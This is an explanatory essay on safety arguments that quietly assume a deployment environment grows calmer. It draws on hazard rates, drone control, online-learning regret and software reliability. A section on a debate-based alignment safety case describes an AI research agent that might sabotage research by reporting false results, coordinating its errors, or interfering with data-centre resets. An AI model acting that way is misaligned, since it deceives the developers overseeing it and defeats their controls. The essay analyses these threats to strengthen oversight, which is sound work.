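# Safety arguments that assume the deployment environment grows calmer over time

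## What a safety argument says about the future

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread, usually after a disaster, to offshore oil and gas (the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988), the railways (the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment), and most recently high-rise housing (the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

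The evidence in a safety case comes from the past, from tests that engineers ran and hours that a machine has already worked, but the claim is about the time after launch. Something has to connect the two, often a premise about the system's surroundings. Some arguments hold only if those surroundings grow easier, with fewer disturbances, fewer or weaker attacks, or fewer unfamiliar situations. That premise, stated or not, is the assumption of a calming environment. It is sometimes true, but people can write, review and approve a safety case without noticing that they have made it.

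### A small safety case

In an invented example, a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, and the manufacturer has to show that the robot is safe around patients. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of an object, evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim.

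The manufacturer claims that the robot will hit a person less than once a year. Its evidence is a trial from March to May, in which the robot made 9,000 trips and hit nobody, and brake tests in which it always stopped within 40 centimetres. The manufacturer argues that later trips will resemble those in the trial, because the trial covered every corridor at every hour, and that a robot that stops in 40 centimetres will miss anyone its sensors detect in time. This argument depends on the assumptions that the floor will get no more slippery, the lights will stay bright enough for the camera, the corridors will get no busier, and nobody will tamper with the machine.

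The trial ended in May. The hospital will run the robot from June until it wears out, perhaps eight years later. The trial provides no measurements from that period, so the safety argument relies on assumptions about conditions that the manufacturer doesn't control. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about robots generally. A building's operator may change a floor treatment or a lift interface, while lighting and wireless performance can drift "with no single event to mark the change". The whole system can become less safe even while every component works as its owner intends.

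A safety claim therefore needs a scope, which is the system version, uses, environment and period it covers. For the robot, the scope might be this model running this software and delivering medicines in these corridors for eight years. The period is the easiest part to leave out, because "the robot is safe in these corridors" sounds complete without it.

### Hazard rate and stationarity

Two technical ideas help in stating what a safety argument assumes about time. The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next unit of time or use, given no failure so far. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the formal version for items that nobody repairs:

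λ(t) = lim (Δt → 0) [F(t + Δt) − F(t)] / [Δt · R(t)]

Here F(t) is the probability that the item has failed by time t, and R(t) is the probability that it has survived until then. The difference in the numerator is the probability of failing during a short interval Δt. Dividing by R(t) limits the calculation to items that have survived until t, and dividing by Δt gives a rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 lamps still work after a year and 9 of those fail during the following week. The hazard rate is then about 9/900, or 1% a week, because the 100 lamps that failed earlier are excluded.

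Writing the hazard rate as λ(t) allows it to rise or fall with age, the season, or what other people do. An engineer who writes plain λ is claiming that the rate is constant. A guarantee with no end date is possible only if λ(t) falls fast enough.

A process is stationary if the probabilities that govern it stay the same over time, and nonstationary if they change. Rainfall is the standard example. Engineers in the United States size drains using a national atlas of heavy rain from NOAA, the weather and ocean agency. An entry gives, for example, the six-hour rainfall that a town has a 20% chance of exceeding in a year. NOAA based the existing atlas, Atlas 14, on the assumption that extreme rainfall does not change significantly over time. It dropped that assumption for Atlas 15, scheduled for publication in 2026 and 2027, and added projections through 2100. Smith (2025), presenting the new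 atlas, reported that its estimates differ from the old ones by up to 20%.

An environment can be stationary without being calm. A stationary climate can produce terrible floods, as long as the odds of one are the same each year. A safety argument that assumes a stationary environment therefore makes a weaker assumption than one that assumes the environment will grow calmer. But that assumption is still a forecast, and both arguments fail if the environment gets worse.

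### Disturbances, attackers and novelty

"The environment will calm down" can mean three different things, and the reasons for believing each are different.

A disturbance is an outside influence, without intent, that pushes a system away from its intended behaviour, such as rain on a storm drain. Installing a drain does not make the next storm smaller, so a forecast of weaker storms would have to come from climatology. Sommer (2026), in *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps*, reported climate experts' view that extreme rainfall in the American Midwest has already worsened and will keep intensifying.

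Attackers deliberately adapt to what they find. A bicycle lock may hold against every thief in a neighbourhood for years, until one of them works out how to open that model of lock and shows the others. After that, its record is very weak evidence that it will keep holding. Attacks can also decline, if the bicycle becomes worthless or the thieves move to easier streets. A safety argument that relies on such a decline has to explain why the particular attackers it considers would lose interest.

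A situation is novel if neither testing nor past operation has covered its kind. A new driver meets many novel situations, such as the first icy bend or the first ambulance coming up behind. After some years on the same roads, they become rare, because each situation the driver has met is one fewer left to meet. This is a real mechanism by which an environment can grow calmer, but it depends on the roads staying the same. If the driver moves to a country where people drive on the other side, novel situations become common again, even though the driver is no less skilled.

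A safety argument may need only one of these to decrease. The robot's manufacturer might have good reason to expect less novelty once the robot has seen every corridor, but no reason to expect lighter traffic.

### A better system in a worse environment

A system that improves is a different thing from an environment that calms, and a record of incidents mixes the two. For attacks the relation is simple multiplication:

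successful attacks per month = attempts per month × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a company's website faces 200 attempted break-ins a month and 2% of them succeed, which makes 4 break-ins. The company fixes faults until only 1% succeed, but over the same period the attempts grow to 600 a month. The company now has 6 break-ins a month, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. The repairs have improved the software, but they are evidence that the danger is shrinking only if attempts grow by a smaller factor than the success rate falls.

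A safety claim can also fail when the system has not changed. *ARC-2* (2026), a framework for checking AI systems continuously against the conditions of their certification, treats this as a separate category. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its test scores may hold steady while its surroundings drift away from those in which the certifier examined it. Repairing the system would be the wrong response, since it has not deteriorated. The framework calls for certifying it under the new conditions or redefining the conditions in which it may operate.

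Traditional engineering practice is better prepared for changes to a system than for changes in its environment. Lee and colleagues observe that in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements, the safety justification stays largely unchanged until the next design change or certification cycle. Engineers document design changes, but the arrival of a new group of thieves creates no such record. With AI, even changes to the system are harder to track, because many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice.

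### How the assumption goes unnoticed

Nobody needs to write "attacks will decline" for an argument to depend on it. Ordinary habits of wording are enough.

Safety arguments often give test results without a date. Because "the filter blocks 98% of attacks" is in the present tense, readers assume it will stay true, but the testers know only that the filter blocked 98% of the attacks they tried in, say, March. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that even a careful argument is hard to date. The case supports the claim that the model is not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It sets a limit, covering "immediate successors" within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable,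 and recommends that reviewers ask every developer how long a case is valid and why. It warns that without some means of keeping it valid, even a well-built case "degrades silently as the system and its environment evolve".

Another habit is to treat a yearly risk as constant. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches 10⁻⁷ per year. A constant limit is unobjectionable, since it can be applied again each year. But a developer who estimates the risk once, at launch, finds it under the limit, and considers the matter closed is assuming that the risk will stay under the limit. The estimate is given "per year" without specifying which year, and the evidence for it is mostly about the first.

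Phrases such as "in the intended environment" also don't specify a time. The UK Defence Standard definition that Habli and colleagues quote describes a system as acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". An engineer can describe that environment as it is today, and a reader will assume the description holds for the system's whole life. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* suggests that when a claim depends on a condition, the description of that condition must become a requirement that someone can verify. If nobody can measure the condition, the record should state what evidence is used instead and what restriction on use goes with it.

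The assumption can also be stated openly and with reasons, which makes it easier to dispute. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with self-driving cars that stay in one city while the season changes. An assessor may believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old, meaning that the probability of failure per driving scenario is no greater. Weather statistics, route characteristics and traffic data can support that belief. It is still unclear how much weight the belief should carry once evidence from the new season arrives, and the paper's framework addresses that question mathematically.

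### A test for finding it

One can test whether a safety argument depends on a calming environment by holding the system fixed, supposing that attacks, disturbances or novelty increase, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

The safety argument for the hospital robot holds up poorly when conditions get harder. If the number of people in the corridors doubles, the robot meets more of them on each trip, and 9,000 trips through quieter corridors no longer support a claim of less than one collision a year. If the cleaners switch to a slippery polish, the robot can no longer be relied on to stop within 40 centimetres. A robot that weighs four kilograms and has a motor too weak to exceed a slow walk has a stronger argument. The claim that it will not seriously injure an adult survives a tenfold increase in traffic, because it doesn't depend on how often the robot bumps into people. The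 claim might fail if somebody strapped a gas cylinder to the top. Few arguments survive every kind of growth, so it is useful to know which kind breaks them and how much of it they can take.

Safety engineers call a reason for doubting a safety case a defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) has a class of "contextual" defeaters, which arise when a system's assumptions do not hold in its operating environment. The growth test is a search for contextual defeaters that have not arisen yet. A failed test shows that the argument includes a forecast that needs its own evidence, such as the assessor's weather and traffic data, but it does not refute the argument.

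Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, raise a similar challenge to a case they built themselves, in which a fictional robotics company lets an AI agent write product code under a safety claim valid for three months. They object that proving oversight adequate on launch day does not show that it will be adequate for a version of the agent that arrives a month later. They answer by tying the claim to a stated configuration: the model version, the software around the model, and its permissions. After any change, the agent may still propose code but cannot merge it into the product until the company reruns its evaluation. This deals well with growth in the agent's own abilities, but all three items belong to the system, and the company cannot freeze outsiders as it can its own configuration.

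### What the scope should contain

Buhl and colleagues say the scope of a frontier AI safety case should describe the system and its intended deployment in detail, including whether the developer will release the model's weights or only offer access through its own servers. It should also state which changes, such as later fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) or wider access, the case already covers and which require an updated case. Finally, it should list any other restrictions, particularly how long the case is valid (they give two years as an example), as well as assumptions and excluded uses.

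A developer who followed this list would avoid most of the wording problems above, but one gap would remain. The changes in the list's examples are decisions, such as granting access to more users. The developer doesn't decide whether attackers learn, so that possibility ends up among the assumptions, where Buhl and colleagues give the example of "a safeguard being resistant to jailbreaking". A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. Testers can measure whether a safeguard resists the jailbreaks that exist at launch, but saying it will stay resistant for two years means predicting what a large number of strangers will think of. Reviewers are supposed to judge whether such assumptions are reasonable, and they can do that only if the developer has written down whether it means resistance at launch or over time.

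The wide range of uses for frontier AI makes this harder. Buhl and colleagues note that developers have released these systems for open-ended use, and that nobody can assess every risk scenario individually. Habli and colleagues add that much of the work on frontier AI safety cases examines a model's capabilities in isolation from any deployment environment. Such a case doesn't describe an environment, so a reviewer can't use it to examine what would happen if something in that environment grew.

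In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize what they call alignment safety cases, the approach that frontier developers and AI alignment researchers have built up since 2024. They write that engineers in established practice start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They say the alignment literature "rarely or insufficiently" treats it that way and concentrates on the decision to deploy. A good part of their criticism concerns neglect of the years before launch, when developers choose training data and methods. Their criticism about the period after launch is fair as a description of emphasis, but too strong if it means that nobody had raised the matter. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss it.

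Buhl and colleagues advise developers to keep measuring, after launch, the quantities on which the safety case depends, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. They also advise updating the case at intervals or when something like a new jailbreak appears. Their sketch of a safety case, which they offer only as an illustration, covers less. It allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for additional training using over 10% of the original computing effort, and it requires a new safety case once those allowances run out. Because the sketch requires a new case only for growth in the system's capability, a developer who copied it could watch attackers improve for a year without having to revisit the argument.

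## Why lasting guarantees need disturbances to fade

### The chance of never failing

Split a system's life into years, and let p_t be its hazard rate in year t, the chance that it fails that year if it has survived until then. To last n years the system has to get through every one of them, so its chance of doing so is a product:

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

The years need not be independent of each other, because each p_t already takes the earlier survival as given.

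Every extra year multiplies the chance of survival by a number below 1, and whether that chance falls to zero depends on the sum of the p_t. Since 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the product is never greater than e^(−(p_1 + … + p_n)), so if the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls to zero. But the chance of ever failing is at most the sum of the yearly chances, so if the p_t add up to 2% over all of time, the system has at least a 98% chance of never failing. Even if the sum is finite but above 100%, the chance of survival stays above zero provided no single p_t equals 1, because from some year onwards the remaining p_t add up to less than 1, and the earlier years only multiply the result by a positive number. A system therefore has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risks have a finite sum, which requires them to fade.

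Imagine four systems that each have a 1% chance of failing in year one.

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 5 years | Survives 100 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 95% | 37% | 0% |
| Halves every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Falls as 1%/t (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| Doubles every year | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Even a perfect measurement of the first year's risk would not distinguish these systems. The system whose risk doubles each year fails in year eight at the latest, because doubling would by then put the risk above 100%.

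The system whose risk falls as 1/t has zero chance of lasting forever, even though its risk shrinks every year, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival takes about 10³⁰ years to drop below one half. Failing in this way is not a good reason to reject a safety argument.

The risk can also be counted per event instead of per year. A program that rewrote its own code a billion times, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal mistake each time, would have a 37% chance of surviving.

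In economics, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to the chance that civilization avoids a catastrophe of its own making. The hazard rate in its model varies continuously as technology advances, and long-run survival is possible only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. One of its examples multiplies a danger that grows as (1 + t)^k by a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2). With k = 0.5, the area is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. With k = 1.5, the hazard rate still falls forever, as 1/√(1 + t), but the area is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A safety argument must therefore show that safety measures gain on the danger fast enough to keep the area finite. Freezing technology does not help in this model either, because a hazard rate that stays at any positive level is the constant case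 from the table.

### A system that corrects its own errors

Many systems don't fail all at once. They drift off target a little, correct themselves, and drift again. Control theory is the mathematics of such systems. Take a drone that tries to hover over a mark, and let x_t be its distance from the mark in metres after t seconds, with the sign showing the side:

x_(t+1) = 0.9 x_t + w_t

Each second the controller removes a tenth of the error, and the wind adds a push w_t, which is the disturbance. Applying the rule again and again gives

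x_t = 0.9^t x_0 + w_(t−1) + 0.9 w_(t−2) + 0.81 w_(t−3) + …

The starting error fades over time, and so does the effect of each gust. The weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so if no single gust pushes the drone farther than some distance, the gusts together can push it at most ten times that distance in the long run.

If the wind fades to nothing, the drone returns to its mark. Eventually every gust pushes the drone less than a millimetre, and the error then settles below a centimetre. Later every gust pushes it less than a tenth of a millimetre, and the error settles below a smaller bound. This continues as the gusts fade, so the error shrinks to zero.

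If the wind keeps blowing but never pushes the drone by more than 0.1 metres a second, the error may not vanish, but in the long run it stays within 1 metre. A drone that starts 5 metres off is within 1.5 metres after 20 seconds and within 1.03 metres after 50.

If the push instead starts at 0.1 and grows by 5% every second, a drone that starts on its mark is 0.667 × (1.05^t − 0.9^t) metres away from it after t seconds. The drone passes 1 metre at second 12, 10 metres at second 56 and 100 metres at second 103, and it eventually passes any limit, even though the controller works exactly as well as before. There is little early warning, because after five seconds the growing push has moved the drone 46 centimetres, and a steady push of 0.1 would have moved it 41.

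Control engineers rarely write "the wind will die down" in a proof, but they may assume that the disturbance has finite energy, meaning that the sum of squares w_0² + w_1² + … is finite. A push of 0.1/t meets this condition, but a steady push of 0.1 doesn't because it adds 0.01 to the sum every second. The assumption therefore rules out steady and growing winds. It also rules out some fading winds, such as a push of 0.1/√t, which fades too slowly to have finite energy even though this drone would still settle.

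Results about finite energy still limit the error in a steady wind, and only the conclusion that the error goes to zero requires the wind to die out. If a drone starts on its mark, the sum of its squared errors up to any moment is at most 100 times the sum of the squared pushes up to that moment, whatever the wind does afterwards. With a steady push of 0.1, the average squared error is therefore at most 100 × 0.01 = 1.

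Input-to-state stability, a property that the mathematician Eduardo Sontag defined in 1989, deals with disturbances that persist. A system has it if its error always satisfies

|x_t| ≤ β(|x_0|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

where β shrinks to zero as time passes, and γ is zero when there is no disturbance and rises with the size of the disturbance. For the drone, β is 0.9^t |x_0| and γ is ten times the largest push. In a bounded wind this gives a permanent limit on the error. In a fading wind it gives an error that goes to zero, because an engineer can restart the clock after the large gusts have passed. In a growing wind the inequality stays true at every moment, but the right-hand side grows too, so no fixed limit follows.

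Not every system that settles in still air has this property. Some disturbances weaken the correction itself, as ice on the propellers might:

x_(t+1) = (0.9 + w_t) x_t

With w at zero, the error shrinks by a tenth each second as before. With w steady at 0.2, it grows by a tenth each second, and an error of 1 metre passes 10 metres after 25 seconds. If w fades to zero, the error eventually shrinks to zero too, however bad the start was. That is a true theorem, but an engineer who relied on it in a steady frost would lose the drone. The argument for this drone depends entirely on the assumption that the environment grows calmer, whereas for the original drone that assumption only improved the conclusion from "within a metre" to "zero".

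### Learning when the target moves

The drone knows where its mark is. A learning system has to find out, and the mark may move while it is looking. In online learning an algorithm makes a choice, sees some evidence of how good the choice was, adjusts, and chooses again. A shop that sets a price every morning and counts its sales every evening is an example. Write f_t(x) for the loss from choice x in round t. The regret after T rounds is

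[f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T)] − [min f_1 + … + min f_T]

that is, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best choices available at each time.

Much of the older theory compares the learner with the best single choice for the whole period, which is an easier standard to meet. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give an example in which the loss is x² for the first half of the time and x² − 2x for the second. The best choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed choice is 1/2, which loses an extra 1/4 in every round. Over T rounds, a learner could match the best fixed choice and still fall T/4 behind the best choice for each round, even though the environment changed only once.

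Besbes and colleagues introduce a variation budget, V_T, to limit how much the environment may change. The change in each round is the largest gap between the new loss and the old one over all possible choices, and the sum of these changes over T rounds must not exceed V_T. They work out the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee, up to constant factors. A loss is convex if it is bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts, and strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.

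| Losses and feedback | Regret if nothing changes | Regret with budget V_T |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, noisy slope | √T | V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex, noisy slope | log T | √(V_T × T) |
| Strongly convex, noisy loss | √T | V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |

Dividing the right-hand column by T gives the average regret per round, which is either the cube root or the square root of V_T/T. The average goes to zero only if V_T/T does, so it does not go to zero when the budget grows in proportion to T. If T is a million, then ignoring constants, the average regret in the first row is about 0.001 with no change and about 0.1 with a budget of 1,000.

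No cleverer algorithm can get around this, as a coin-toss example shows. Suppose a learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 in each round, before a fair coin decides whether the loss is 0.1x or −0.1x. On average the learner can only break even, while somebody who knew each toss in advance would gain 0.1 per round. The average regret therefore stays at 0.1 per round forever, and the loss also changes by an average of 0.1 per round. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2018) gives the general reason, which is that successive losses have to be close enough for feedback from earlier rounds to be informative about later ones.

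When V_T/T does go to zero, a crude method is enough. Besbes and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and restart it from scratch after each batch of Δ rounds. The total regret is at most the regret within a batch (measured against the best fixed choice) times the number of batches, plus 2ΔV_T to account for the target moving within batches. Longer batches give the learner more data, but more of it is out of date. If the regret within a batch is √Δ, the best compromise is a batch of about (T/V_T)^(2/3) rounds, which produces the rate in the first row of the table. With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, the algorithm should restart about every 100 rounds.

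The condition on V_T/T is a mild form of the assumption that the environment grows calmer. The environment can keep changing forever if the changes shrink. In an example from Besbes and colleagues, the target never settles, but it moves by 1/√t in round t, so the budget grows only as √T. The condition also allows sudden large changes if they become rare enough. But an environment that meets the condition can still be harsh, as a stationary one can. This limits what we can conclude about safety from regret, because a learner with zero regret still does harm if every available choice does harm.

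A developer who restarts on this schedule also has to forecast V_T. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) studies a learner that lacks this forecast, sees only the results of its own choices and uses only data from a recent window. If the window is fixed without knowing the budget, the guarantee becomes useless once the budget reaches about T^(1/3), which is 100 for a million rounds. The paper fixes this by adding a second learner that picks the window length by trial and error, which gives regret of order V_T^(1/4) × T^(3/4), leaving out the number of dimensions. This is worse than with a known budget, but average regret per round still goes to zero if the budget grows as T raised to a power below 1. Prediction methods that adapt to drift also require choosing how much old data to keep.

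### A measure that looks good while regret grows

A more recent impossibility result carries the need for limits on change over to losses with many valleys, such as those of neural networks. Finding the lowest valley is usually out of the question there, so Hallak (2026), in *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization*, measures something more modest: how large a correction one more step downhill would make. (The "stationarity" of the title refers to flat points of a loss, where that correction is zero, and not to a stationary environment.)

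Hallak proves that, unless something restricts how the losses change, the total of these corrections can grow in proportion to T for any algorithm that chooses before it sees the loss. In the proof, an opponent waits for each choice and then tilts the loss so that the right correction has a fixed size c. After T rounds the corrections total at least cT. The opponent can do this with slopes that stay within a fixed limit, as long as it can change the loss every round. If there is a budget on how much the slopes change, Hallak bounds the total for a method that nearly solves each round's problem before moving on. The bound is the sum of an initial term, the accumulated inexactness of those solutions, and the budget.

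He also warns about a popular way of scoring such algorithms, which averages the losses over a sliding window of recent rounds and checks how well the current choice does on that average. Suppose the choice x lies between −1 and 1, and the loss alternates between Mx and −Mx. Over any window with an even number of rounds, the losses cancel and the average is zero for every choice, so a learner that always picks 0 gets a perfect score. But the best choice in each round would have gained M, so the learner's true regret after T rounds is MT.

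The alternating slopes change by 2M every round, so the total change in this environment far exceeds any budget that would allow vanishing regret, but the windowed score does not show this. A safety team that tracks only a monthly average error rate could miss a similar problem if the errors that matter come from changes within the month.

### A safety case that relies on continued training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes a safety argument that relies on continued learning. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI players contest an answer and a simulated human judge decides which one gets the reward. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy even when the players know more than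 the judge. When doing research, the agent runs in an offline data centre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre.

According to the sketch, training has brought the players close to equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy, and near equilibrium the agent errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The sketch's other two claims are that the error rate in deployment will not drift above a somewhat higher ceiling, ε, and that errors at that rate are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

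The claim about drift covers the time after launch and relies on continued training. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and every k steps the company retrains the model with the same reward as before. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue that this training will account for any shift in the agent's work. They ask for evidence about the set-up, such as whether updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model. Because their sketch covers the time after launch, it is an exception to the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that alignment safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy.

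The claim rests on a regret bound from Christiano (2021), *Low-Stakes Alignment*. If one decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, and k is the delay before retraining, then with a perfect training objective the agent's total shortfall against an aligned system after T decisions is of order ρk√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, the average shortfall per decision is about 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. The bound requires a convex loss and a fixed aligned model for comparison. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so Christiano offers the bound for them as a reasonable expectation, not a theorem. He expects similar methods to work when the comparison model changes, and would be content with a comparison to the single most competent aligned model at the end of training.

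A comparison with a single fixed model allows the questions to change by any amount, provided one aligned model would have handled them all, because a model can give different answers to different questions. Problems arise when the best model changes over time. This can happen because an action that was harmless in March is harmful in June and nothing in the input shows the difference, or because the model is too small to be good at everything at once. Retraining loops can also cause it, if the agent's own output changes the work it later has to do.

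For convex losses, *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) measures regret against a target that can follow any path, where P_T is the total distance it travels over T rounds. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret is of order √(T(1 + P_T)) and proves that no algorithm can guarantee a better order. The algorithm runs several learners side by side, some adjusting quickly and some slowly, and gives more weight to those that do well, so it works without P_T being known in advance. If the total distance is limited, regret stays of order √T. If the target's movement per round shrinks to zero, average regret still goes to zero. If the target keeps moving by 0.01 every round, the bound on average regret settles at around 0.1, ignoring constants.

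Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not say how fast the environment may change. A rough calculation shows what their claim needs. Suppose that each retraining brings the error rate back to ε′, and that between retrainings it rises by d per step. The rate then stays below ε as long as

k × d ≤ ε − ε′

With ε′ at 0.1%, ε at 0.5% and retraining every 100 steps, the error rate may rise by up to 0.004 percentage points per step. Drift at this rate can continue forever, so the argument needs a limit on how fast the environment drifts, but doesn't need the environment to grow calmer. If the drift rate doubles, the company has to retrain twice as often. If it keeps growing, it will overtake any fixed retraining schedule, just as the growing wind overtook the drone.

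The sketch also does not guarantee that harm will fade. In a footnote, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues give a fuller bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because the agent keeps making errors at the rate ε′ even when nothing drifts. The argument therefore depends on low stakes. Sabotage has to require some number Z of bad actions within a single run, and the agent has to be unlikely to take that many before the reset.

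Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, sabotage takes at least 10 errors, and errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of sabotage in a run is about one in ten million. At 0.5% it is about 3%, so with two runs a day, sabotage would happen about twice a month. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a scheming agent would coordinate its errors, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues conservatively treat each error as the worst possible one.

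They also point out that Z may not stay constant. Continued training can make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent may need fewer bad actions to do the same damage. In the example, if Z falls from 10 to 3 while the error rate stays at 0.1%, the chance of sabotage per run rises from one in ten million to 8%. The retraining that holds the error rate down would then weaken another part of the argument, and monitoring only the error rate would not reveal this.

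Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. They accept that the claims about drift and about tolerable errors both fail in high-stakes settings, where a few errors are enough for disaster and retraining corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it.

### Guarantees that do without calm

Most of the difficulty above comes from asking for a guarantee that lasts forever, which hardly anyone needs. Over a fixed period, the chance of failure is at most the sum of the p_t in that period, and this sum can be small even while the risk is growing. Suppose a regulator accepts a total risk of 5%, and the risk in year one is 1%. If the risk stays constant, the claim can run for five years. If the risk doubles every year, the claim can run for two, because the third year would bring the total to 7%. Neither claim assumes that the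 environment grows calmer. But the developer still needs a forecast to choose between five years and two, because the first year's data do not show how the risk will change.

A bound on disturbances can give an even stronger guarantee. If no push exceeds 0.1, the drone stays within 1 metre of its mark indefinitely, even if the wind blows at full strength every second. This requires only that the wind never exceed a stated level, which is a much weaker condition than requiring it to drop. But the bound must hold for every push. If each push independently has a 99.9% chance of staying under 0.1, the chance that every push does so for 1,000 seconds is 37%. This is the constant case in the survival table again, except that a single larger push need not carry the drone past its limit.

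The two ideas also work together when conditions are getting worse. Suppose an engineer knows only that the drone starts on its mark, and that the push starts at no more than 0.1 and grows by no more than 5% a second. Input-to-state stability then guarantees that the drone stays within 2 metres of its mark for 15 seconds. The guarantee is cautious, since even under the strongest push these limits allow, the drone would not drift 2 metres until second 24.

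The corresponding approach in online learning is to accept an average regret that never vanishes and ask whether it is small enough. If the losses change by 0.001 per round forever, the cube-root rate gives an average regret of about 0.1. Because of the cube root, halving the average regret requires cutting the rate of change to an eighth.

The 12-hour runs in the debate sketch are a sensible finite horizon of this kind. The reset clears whatever the agent has prepared in the data centre, unless the agent can interfere with the reset or coordinate across runs. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues list both as possible objections. The reset doesn't undo what the agent has learned from continued training, so each run needs its own estimates of the error rate and Z.

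The source of a bound matters more than its form. A drone operator can enforce a bound on wind by grounding the drone whenever the forecast exceeds it. An AI company can likewise limit how many actions an agent takes before a reset, or what it can access. The company can also limit how many requests a stranger sends to a model, but it can't limit how ingenious those requests are.

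## Arguments from a record of safe operation

Most operators can't enforce limits on their surroundings, so they argue that because the machine has run for years without hurting anyone, it will continue to run safely. Some claim that the failure rate has been falling and will keep falling, while others claim only that it has been low and will stay low, which requires a weaker assumption about the environment.

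### A finite stock of faults

The case for a falling rate comes from software reliability growth models. A program leaves development with some number of faults, and a fault does nothing until some input triggers it. Then the program fails, a programmer removes the fault, and one fewer is left. If there are N faults and each causes failures at the same rate b, the expected failure rate after t hours of use is

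λ(t) = N b e^(−bt)

There can never be more than N failures, so the risks have the finite sum that a lasting guarantee requires.

Some faults are easier to trigger than others. Suppose a program has 10 faults that each come up about once in 100 hours of use, and 100 faults that each come up about once in 10,000 hours. At first it fails about every 9 hours. After 500 hours of use and repair, the programmers have removed nearly all of the common faults and about 5 of the rare ones, and the program fails about every 98 hours. The failure rate has dropped by 91%, although about 95 of the 110 faults are still there. The next 500 hours reduce it by only another 11%. Programmers tend to find the most easily triggered faults first, so anyone who extrapolates from the early drop in the failure rate will be too optimistic.

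A cautious engineer can bound the expected failure rate without guessing how rare the remaining faults are, given only a cap on the number of faults. A fault with rate r is still there after t hours with probability e^(−rt), so it adds r e^(−rt) to the expected failure rate. Whatever r is, this is at most about 0.37/t, because a frequent fault is probably gone by then and a rare one seldom causes a failure. N faults together add at most 0.37N/t. For the 110 faults after 10,000 hours, the limit is one failure per 250 hours, and the true figure is one per 270.

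Accidental faults behave roughly this way when people keep using a program for the same job, report its failures, and repair it without adding new faults. The software in a lift that has served the same building for twenty years comes close to meeting these conditions, but a program that gains new features every month doesn't, because each release brings new faults. Security flaws don't follow the pattern, since attackers search for them and share what they find.

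A program can also become more dangerous over time without being changed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) recounts that one of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault, which had been there from the start, became more dangerous as they gained experience.

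### Proven in use

A proven-in-use argument uses a component's service history to conclude that the component is reliable enough for a new role. It assumes only that the failure rate will stay the same, not that it will fall.

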